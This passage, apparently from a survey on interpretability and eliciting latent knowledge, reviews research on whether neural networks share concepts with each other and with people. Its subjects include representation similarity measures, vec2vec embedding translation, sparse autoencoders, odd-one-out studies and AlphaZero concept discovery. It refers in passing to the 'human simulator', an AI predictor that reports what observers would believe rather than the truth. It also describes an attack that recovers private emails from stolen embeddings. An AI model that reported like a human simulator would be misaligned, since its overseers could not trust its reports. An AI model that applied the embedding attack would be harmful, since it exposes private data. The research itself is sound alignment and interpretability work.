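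The alternatives to the truth were also fairly easy to distinguish from it. Bob's mistakes came from simple rules, whereas in the vault example the alternative is what an intelligent observer would conclude from convincing evidence. Mallen and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark by Roger and colleagues that comes closer. Its models learn from several indirect measurements of an outcome, and a method has to predict the outcome itself after training only on cases where the measurements are accurate. In that benchmark too, people can say in advance what the outcome is.

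None of the scores would reveal a concept that has no human counterpart. A verbaliser can only answer in words, and its training rewards words that a person or another language model has already supplied. If the target's activations encoded something that no English phrase describes, the verbaliser would still produce a phrase. An auditor checking that phrase against a list of known secrets would mark it wrong, and could not tell whether the verbaliser had misread the activations or the concept was missing from the list.

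## Measurements of how far neural networks agree with one another

If different minds converge on the same concepts, separately trained neural networks should represent images and text in similar ways. Researchers can test this without putting any concept into words, by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing their activations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed that networks' representations are converging, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. Later tests mostly support a weaker claim.

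### Two measures and their chance scores

A network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers that researchers read from one of its layers. To compare two networks, they check whether inputs with similar vectors in one also have similar vectors in the other. They can't compare the vectors number by number, because they may differ in length and the seventeenth number in one has no particular connection to the seventeenth in the other.

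Nearest-neighbour overlap does this with short lists. For each input, researchers find the k other inputs with the most similar vectors in the first network, do the same in the second, and calculate

overlap = (number of inputs on both lists) / k

Researchers can compare two networks by listing each input's k nearest neighbours in each network, finding the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, and averaging this overlap over all the inputs. If k is 10 and the two lists for a photograph of a spaniel have two entries in common, the overlap for that photograph is 0.2. To compare an image network with a text network, researchers give photographs to the first and their captions to the second. Unrelated networks share some neighbours by chance, with an expected overlap of k/(n − 1) for n inputs, which is about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and lists of ten.

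Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. Researchers make a table for each network, in which the cell for inputs i and j holds the dot product of their vectors, a number that is large when long vectors point the same way. They subtract the row and column averages, which gives tables K and L, and calculate

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two networks' tables are identical up to scale, and rotating all of a network's vectors together doesn't change it. Huh and colleagues thought the score was stricter than they needed, because it also counts how each network relates unconnected items, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

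The chance score for CKA can be large. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it grows with the length of the vectors relative to the number of inputs. For n inputs, each represented by a vector of d random numbers, the chance score is about d/(n + d), or 0.5 when d and n are both 1,024. Real activations vary mainly in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but wide networks still tend to look more alike than narrow ones.

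Reporting only the best-matching layers also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually score every pair and report the highest result. With networks of 24 and 32 layers, any of 768 pairs could score high by chance. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so their raw scores can rise with size even if the networks have nothing in common.

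### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks develop more similar representations as they learn from more data and more tasks, because they recover more about the events that photographs and sentences describe. The paper treats photographs and sentences as shadows of those events, as Plato compared the objects people perceive to shadows of a more real world.

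"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compares 78 vision networks. It counts how many of 19 classification tasks each network can handle, defined as reaching at least 80% of the best network's score, and measures how often pairs of networks pick the same nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that handled many tasks resembled one another closely, while weaker networks varied more.

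They then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. The highest overlap was 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. This is about sixteen times chance but far below 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or real disagreement. Some of the best-matching vision networks were versions of CLIP, which learns from captions as well as images, so their match with language models is not independent evidence of agreement.

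Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also worked out an idealised case in which convergence has to happen. Suppose a network learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. If it learns this perfectly, the dot product of the observations' vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

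PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If dogs appear in one scene in 100, leashes in one in 1,000 and both together in one in 2,000, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, and the PMI is the logarithm of 50. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, the images occur together as often as the matching sentences, so a vision network and a language network arrive at the same table of dot products. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem similarly assumes that both agents give the same observations the same probabilities.

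Real images and sentences don't match one to one. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They expect networks to agree only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did increase agreement.

### Correcting for chance

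Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance scores directly. They kept the images in order, shuffled the captions so that images and captions no longer corresponded, and recalculated the score many times. They took as a threshold the score that only 5% of shuffles would exceed, set anything below it to zero, and rescaled the rest:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the reported score was the highest across all pairs of layers, the score for each shuffle was also the highest across all pairs.

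They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images as the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on nearby inputs showed no agreement after correction, which suggests that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Video models gave much the same results.

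Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than claiming that the networks' whole geometry converges, since matching geometry implies matching neighbourhoods but not the reverse. The correction doesn't undermine the original study's main evidence, because Huh and colleagues had relied on nearest-neighbour overlap after finding only a weak trend with CKA. But Huh and colleagues' hypothesis goes beyond this evidence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks criteria for agreement from lenient to strict, and finds that they claim agreement at the strictest level while their evidence comes from near the most lenient.

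### Larger collections of images

Even the local agreement may involve images that are not very similar, because each image's ten nearest neighbours were chosen from only 1,024 images. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 queries but looked for their neighbours in collections of a million and then 15 million images. For one vision network and one language model, the overlap on lists of ten fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries, which is still far above chance. When they lengthened the lists to 1% of each collection, the agreement stayed stable. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models also kept their agreement as the collection grew.

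They explain the drop with an example. Given a photograph of a car and a small collection, both networks may pick other cars because the collection contains nothing closer. In a large collection, the vision network may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so they think the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also agreement about broad categories.

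Two networks could both have concepts for "car", "pose" and "model of car" but weight them differently when deciding which car is most similar. Their nearest-neighbour overlap would then be low even though they shared every concept. A caption may also leave out the pose, leaving the language model with no information about it. Because nearest-neighbour overlap can't distinguish a missing concept from one that counts for less, a low score is less discouraging for translation than it might seem.

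Researchers also disagree about whether the trend is continuing. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it keeps rising if the captions are clean and informative enough, though it remains well below the agreement between models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues also tried richer captions, which did not produce agreement on fine detail. Both findings could be right if better captions mainly improve agreement on broad categories. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), however, concludes that vision and language models also share subtle distinctions.

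Another test is whether a concept from one network works inside another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The vectors from vision and language models mostly match after a single rotation, fitted on only some of the words. The researchers then took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the part of a vision–language model's activations that represents one region of an image. The vision–language model changed its answer about which object was there. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the translated vector had the intended effect. But a vision–language model has learned from text as well as images, and the test covers only concepts that people have words for.

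### Translating between text-embedding models with no dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went beyond measuring agreement and built a translator between text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Models built on different underlying networks gave the same passage almost unrelated vectors, with a cosine similarity close to 0, where 1 would mean that the vectors point the same way.

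In the scenario vec2vec addresses, an attacker has stolen a database of vectors but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. The attacker knows that the texts are in English and can run a different embedding model on any text. The attacker does not have both models' vectors for any passage, so there are no matched pairs from which to learn a translation. The researchers trained vec2vec on a million vectors from each model. The two sets came from different passages in Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia.

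Each embedding model has its own input adapter, A₁ or A₂, which converts its vectors into a shared format. It also has an output adapter, B₁ or B₂, which converts the shared format back into the model's own. A network T, common to both models, sits between the input and output adapters. To translate a vector x from the first model to the second, vec2vec calculates

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

and it uses A₂, T and B₁ for the other direction.

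Training adjusts all of these parts at once to meet several requirements. Translated vectors should look like genuine ones, so a separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Other discriminators do the same for the shared format, so that vectors from both models look alike there. Vec2vec must also convert a vector into the shared format and back without changing it, and translate it into the other model's space and back with little loss. Finally, training penalises translations that distort how similar the vectors are to one another.

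A translator could fool the discriminators while swapping passages about cooking with passages about football, because the vectors as a whole would still look realistic. The round-trip requirement prevents it from merging different passages into one, and the similarity requirement rules out most swaps. De Blanc's map between two models of a corridor had to pass a similar round-trip test. When Jha and colleagues removed the round-trip requirement, the similarity requirement or the discriminators for the shared format, the translator they tested stopped finding the right passages altogether.

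To test vec2vec, researchers translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether each result was closer to the correct passage's vector than to those of 8,191 others. Between models built on different underlying networks, it was right 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair, and the average cosine similarity to the correct vector was between 0.74 and 0.87. Standard matching algorithms were right about 0% of the time, even though they had the easier task of pairing up vectors of the same passages from both models. Models with the same underlying network are a weak test, because their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without any translation. Vec2vec also worked between a small model and one with 4 billion parameters, 37 times as many, choosing correctly from 1,024 passages about 90% of the time.

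The translations preserved some of the meaning. The researchers used an existing tool to reconstruct texts from the translated vectors, and for some pairs of models the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of 50 sampled company emails. They used another language model to judge whether a reconstruction revealed anything, so a correct name or topic could be enough to count.

The translators performed worse on unfamiliar text. They still did well on most tweets, but on medical records the accuracy of translation between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Translating into CLIP's embedding space gave the right passage at most 35% of the time. When translated captions were used to search 5,000 images, the correct image was among the top 16 in 23% of cases, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself.

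Training was also unreliable. In a test with fifteen random starting points, only three runs succeeded for a pair of unrelated models, and Jha and colleagues selected the best of several runs for their main results. Someone without a dictionary would need a way to tell a successful run from a failed one. The method needs a lot of data too. One translator's accuracy was 92% with a million vectors from one of the models, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000.

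Vec2vec is the best evidence so far that two models can share enough structure for translation without paired examples. An enormous number of maps could make one model's vectors resemble the other's, and training sometimes found one that was close to correct. But both models had learned from human text for much the same purpose, and both sets of vectors came from the same collection of passages. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks that share a training objective and a type of data. People and an AI predictor would differ on both, and nobody has a large set of vectors from a human mind to train on.

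### Sparse autoencoders

Vec2vec translates whole passages, whereas someone who wants to read a model's knowledge needs its individual concepts. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding them. One part, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero. The other part, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

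The W's and b's are numbers learned in training, and σ sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a penalty for using many features at once, though some versions instead allow only a fixed number. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Many hoped this would give them a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

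If such a list existed and the method could find it, training twice on the same model should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. An algorithm paired the features to maximize total similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if comparing encoders and comparing decoders gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared.

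Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Overlap was lower between autoencoders with more features and increased with longer training. An older design that penalises the total strength of the active features was more stable than a newer one that allows a fixed number of features to be active.

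Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would settle on one set of features. They moved features between autoencoders of different sizes, mostly on the language model GPT-2 Small, and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some features in larger dictionaries were new. A dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Others were finer versions of existing features. In earlier work, a feature for Base64-encoded text had split into three in a larger dictionary.

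Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, uses two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one, so a penalty on active features favours it even though "blue square" contains nothing that "blue" and "square" don't. Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. They found no dictionary size at which the features stopped changing, though they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

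These results reflect the autoencoders more than the model, because both autoencoders in Paulo and Belrose's comparison were trained on the same network. A feature in an autoencoder's dictionary therefore isn't necessarily one of the model's concepts. The results don't refute Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions form an approximately discrete set, because penalizing active features doesn't test for natural latents.

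Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across random starts account for most of the performance in reconstructing the activations and predicting the next word. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them still cover the same small set of directions in each run, but each run divides those directions up differently, much as two people could describe one floor plan using axes at different angles. In Eisenstat's theory of condensation, two good models of the same data agree on bundles of latents but may disagree on the individual latents. Matching groups of features may therefore work better than matching features one by one.

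### Similar geometry and the same concept

Networks may agree for reasons that have little to do with the world, since they learn from overlapping data that people made and many have similar designs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, whereas trained models scored 0.612. A high score can therefore come from the models' design and the inputs alone. The study also found that trained models with similar representations disagreed in their reasoning. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species but whose areas for planning and controlling movement differ widely.

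Two networks may arrange their concepts in the same geometry without the matching positions standing for the same concepts. Researchers found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. If two networks both had a perfectly regular circle, rotating one by a seventh of a turn would match Monday with Tuesday without changing any distances. Vec2vec can succeed because the vectors for millions of real passages are arranged much less regularly, but a small group of concepts might be arranged too regularly to determine the correct match.

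*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that the platonic representation hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If an animal's internal signal appears when it sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in the dark, the signal could mean "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". The vault example has the same ambiguity, because a network that tracks the diamond and one that tracks people's beliefs about it could have a similarity score close to 1 on a thousand ordinary photographs.

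## Measurements of how far neural networks agree with people

Neural networks can agree with one another about which inputs are similar and still organise the world differently from people. Interpreting a model's knowledge in human terms depends on agreement between the model and people, which is harder to measure than agreement between networks because researchers can't read a person's concepts from a list of activations. Psychologists instead infer them from many simple choices, and researchers have begun to give the same choices to neural networks.

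### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one that is least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which describes a way of analysing these choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early account of the main dataset, describes how people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, they might instead pair the milk with the wine, since both are drinks.

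The objects come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 common objects with photographs. They can form about 1.06 billion groups of three, and 12,340 online participants have judged about 4.7 million of these, or 0.44%.

To turn the choices into a concept space, researchers give each object a list of weights, one for each dimension, and allow no negative weights. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their lists, xᵢ · xⱼ. The probability that people pair i with j and leave out k is

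P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

If the suit and the car each have a weight of 1 on a dimension for human-made things, and the flamingo shares no dimension with either, the probability that people leave out the flamingo is e/(e + 2), or 58%. If both weights were 2, it would be 96%. An algorithm adjusts all the weights to fit the recorded choices, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Researchers then look at the objects with the largest weights on each dimension and give the dimension a name, such as "animal-related" or "red".

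People often disagree about the odd one out, so even a perfect model of the average person could predict only about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for random guessing.

### Language models on everyday objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the same 4.7 million groups of three objects. GPT-3.5 read a short description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the photographs. Du and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional space to each model's choices. They chose 66 to match the number an earlier study had found in people, so the equal numbers are not evidence of agreement. However, predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for both models and for people.

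The contents of the dimensions are better evidence of how far the models agree with people. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's 66 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Both models and people had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. The models divided some areas more finely than people did. For example, GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock.

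Several human dimensions had no counterpart in either model, including those for white, red and black objects. GPT-3.5 was given definitions that seldom mention colour, and its choices became more like people's when the descriptions covered the particular photograph. But Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black, which may mean only that colour had little effect on its judgements of similarity. People also seemed to weigh more properties at once. Explaining nearly all of the predictable part of their choices took 7 to 13 dimensions per object, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

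Agreement is weaker when the comparison depends on appearance alone. *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a conference abstract, reports that GPT-4o and people made the same choice in 47% of groups of three materials.

### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network can't answer questions, so they worked out its choices from its activations. For any three photographs, they calculated the dot product of each pair's activations in the second-to-last layer and counted the photograph outside the highest-scoring pair as the odd one out. They did this 20 million times with 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. This time the algorithm determined the number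 of dimensions, which was 70 for the network and 68 for people.

Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, judged whether each one was about appearance or meaning. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being food or a tool. The network's dimensions were more often about appearance, or a mixture of the two, such as "green and organic". Mahner and colleagues found the same bias toward appearance in four other networks. It was smaller in CLIP, which was trained with captions.

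Many of the network's dimensions still looked like human ones, and three standard checks supported the labels people gave them. Heat maps showed that a dimension responded to the relevant part of a photograph. Images generated to score highly on a dimension matched its label. Changing an object's colour or shape mostly changed the expected dimensions. But a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed differences that these checks had missed. The network's animal dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and wire mesh. Its string dimension also responded to other thin, curved things. The label "animal" would therefore have misled someone who relied on it, because the dimension responded to something that usually, but not always, accompanies animals.

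Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. For example, a person might pair a strawberry with a cherry, and leave out a shoe, because both are fruit. A network might do so because both are small and red. The difference would appear only with other objects, such as a strawberry, a banana and a red button. High agreement on one set of objects therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on a set where appearance and meaning conflict.

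### Categories and their typical members

Language models have a different weakness. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 of them with ratings from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. People rated a robin as a typical bird, for instance, and a dress as more typical clothing than a sticking plaster.

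Shani and colleagues first grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors inside each model, without telling the algorithm what the categories were. They measured how well these groups matched the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Every model scored above chance, and the average was about 0.55 using each model's best layer.

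The researchers then checked whether a model's vector for "bird" was closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vectors for less typical birds. In models that generate text, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings of typicality was mostly below 0.15. BERT, an older model that does not generate text, reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best usually matched the typicality ratings less well. A network may therefore have a recognisable category of birds without putting robins near its centre.

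A model could fail this test and still store how typical a robin is, in some form other than its closeness to the word "bird". Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by the information needed to say which category an item belongs to, plus the average spread of the items within each category. Groups formed from the models' vectors scored better than human categories, but the algorithm that formed those groups minimises the spread, so it had a built-in advantage.

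### Training networks to judge similarity as people do

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared vision networks with people at three levels of abstraction, then tried to make the networks agree more closely with people. They asked 473 people to choose the odd one out of three photographs. In some sets the photographs came from broadly different categories, in some they all came from a single category, and in others two shared a category and the third did not.

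Their training method, AligNet, starts with a large vision network and fits a linear map to its vectors so that its choices match people's on THINGS. The adjusted network, called the teacher, made the same choice as people 61.7% of the time on test data, close to the limit of about 67%. Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher to sort a much larger collection of photographs into clusters. They drew groups of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how strongly the teacher favoured each pair. Finally, they fine-tuned other networks to reproduce these results, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters. This way, a limited set of human judgements could supply an unlimited number of training examples.

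| Photographs compared | Agreement with people before training | Agreement after training | How often one person agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From a single category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks can score higher than people because the right answer is the majority's choice, and any one person often departs from it.

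Before the training, the networks agreed with people most about the boundaries between categories. Some had learned those boundaries from labels that people wrote, so they didn't arrive at them independently. The networks agreed with people much less about which categories belong together. One network placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and the training moved lizards closer to other animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better networks did before the training, or slightly better, but much worse than the networks did after it.

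The networks didn't seem to lose much knowledge in the training. When they classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. Closer agreement with people's similarity judgements may also make a network easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that, across six vision models, interpretability was strongly correlated with agreement with people's broad similarity judgements, but not with performance on standard tasks. Six models is a small sample, though.

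A developer could therefore use a method like AligNet to prepare a predictor for translation. But the method trains a network to reproduce human judgements, so it doesn't protect against the human simulator. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

### Does agreement rise with capability?

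Leo Gao worried that models might share human concepts at one level of capability and lose them at a higher one. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether agreement with people is rising, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether they read a model's activations or ask it questions.

Studies of activations find that larger networks agree with people little better than smaller ones. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that the size and design of vision networks had essentially no effect on how well they matched people's choices. The training data and objective mattered much more. Shani and colleagues found that a version of BERT with 340 million parameters matched human categories as well as some language models 100 times larger.

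Studies that ask models questions find that larger models agree more with people. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 objects, asking "which of these two is most similar to the third?" They fitted a space to each model's answers, rotated and scaled it to match the human space, and measured how much of the human space it explained. The correlation between this score and the number of parameters was 0.45. When they considered all the models' features together, the best predictor was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Some of this effect may come from the test itself, since a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may answer badly whatever its concepts are.

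The trend may not hold for the strongest models. Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, and several open models with much lower scores on a standard reasoning benchmark agreed with people more than it did. The results from leading models are too few to show that agreement falls with capability, but they show that a more capable model isn't always more human-like. FastText, a much smaller and older system that gives each word a fixed vector, also matched people notably well.

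Training on images hasn't reliably increased agreement with people either. Du and colleagues found that Gemini's choices were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were. But Studdiford and colleagues found slightly lower agreement for models trained on images as well as text, after accounting for other differences. *Aligned Machine* (2026) reports that models that turn text into vectors agreed with people's comparisons 57% to 69% of the time, compared with 52% to 57% for those that also handle images.

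A single model's answers can agree with people much better than its activations do. In Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, Du and colleagues found that the similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while the similarities between its activations correlated at 0.42. In Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the figures were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap for sarcasm, slang and other kinds of sentence. Models' judgements agreed fairly well with people's on the surface, but the pattern of similarities among the sentences agreed much less.

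*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts have much the same structure whether they list an object's features or compare objects. GPT-3's answers to one kind of question explained 69% to 82% of the variation in people's answers across three tasks, but less than half of the variation in its own answers to other tasks. GPT-3 may have been good at imitating typical human answers to each question without drawing on one set of concepts. Newer models may be more consistent.

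One explanation for these results is that larger models are better at predicting people's similarity judgments. Like a human simulator, a model could do this without organising its own knowledge the way people do. Asking it which object is the odd one out therefore can't settle whether its concepts match ours. Reading its activations is more direct, but researchers must choose a layer and a measure of similarity, and a poor choice could hide concepts the model has.

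### Where agreement is weakest

Where models and people disagree depends on the type of model and the test. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, asked 20 Mandarin speakers and five language models to rate 766 words on ten properties, such as motion, time, emotion and social meaning. They used the ratings to predict how closely the brain activity of 22 people listening to stories followed the storyteller's. Overall, the models' ratings predicted this about as well as people's did, and larger models came closer to the human pattern. But the underlying patterns differed, most of all for emotion, social meaning and whether something is alive.

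*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words and found the main gap in features that depend on the senses and on movement. Both studies found that text alone leaves gaps where people rely on experience, but they differ on which experience matters most. Studdiford and colleagues, who asked about objects, found lower agreement for animals and food than for furniture and containers. By contrast, the 2022 study of vision networks found that the networks represented animals and food well but did badly on objects related to royalty or sport.

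The best evidence that language models agree with people is about which things belong to ordinary categories, such as birds and furniture. For vision networks, the best evidence is about the boundaries between such categories. The evidence is weaker for how those categories relate to each other and for distinctions within them. Someone translating a model's knowledge therefore can't assume that the model shares a concept with people just because the concept is common.

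### Human answers as the standard

Nearly all of these tests use everyday objects or common words. The objects in THINGS all have names that ordinary people know, and people took the photographs. Most of the models had also learned from text or images that people made, which favours agreement. The people who judged the THINGS objects were also a narrow group, mostly English speakers who found paid work online. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that concepts may vary between individuals and cultures.

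The tasks also concern what kind of thing an object is, not what has happened to it. A model could agree with people about diamonds, rings and glass but have no easily read variable for whether a particular diamond is still in its vault. Two systems that group objects alike may not share concepts for events, plans or causes, which the vault's owner would also need.

The main limitation of these tests is that they treat people's choices as the right answers. Suppose people are asked which of a whale, a shark and a cow is the odd one out, and most choose the cow. A model that chose the shark, because whales and cows are both mammals, would be marked wrong. So would a model that had found a useful grouping no biologist had noticed. A low score can mean that a model failed to learn a human concept or that it learned a better one, and the score alone doesn't show which.

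## Experiments with concepts that people had no word for

Chess offers a better standard than human answers for judging a concept that people don't have, because the best programs have long been stronger than any person, and a move that puzzles a grandmaster may still be correct. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched a chess program for concepts that human players seemed to lack, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

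### Chess concepts that players could learn but not name

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could still accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from the network's activations. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis in a way that agreement between models trained on human text can't, because people didn't select the games AlphaZero learned from. However, people invented the rules of chess, and those rules may leave only a few good ways to think about a position.

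To find the concepts that people lack, Schut and colleagues used both parts of AlphaZero. A neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept usually explains the preference. For example, the preferred line might make White's pieces more active. They represented the concept as a vector v in one layer of the network and required

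v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

after every move t, where z⁺ₜ is the layer's activations on the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activations on a weaker line. When the point of a line is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors meet these conditions, so the method takes the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. Nobody has to name the concept or label any positions.

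The researchers concentrated on two late layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They also looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. A concept that explains the difference is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

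This produced far more vectors than anyone could study, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected positions that fitted it. They then found a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In some cases, students learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of examples as from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

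The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the main directions in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors. The test is objective, but it measures what appears in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a player might understand an idea but seldom have a chance to use it.

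The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

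| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
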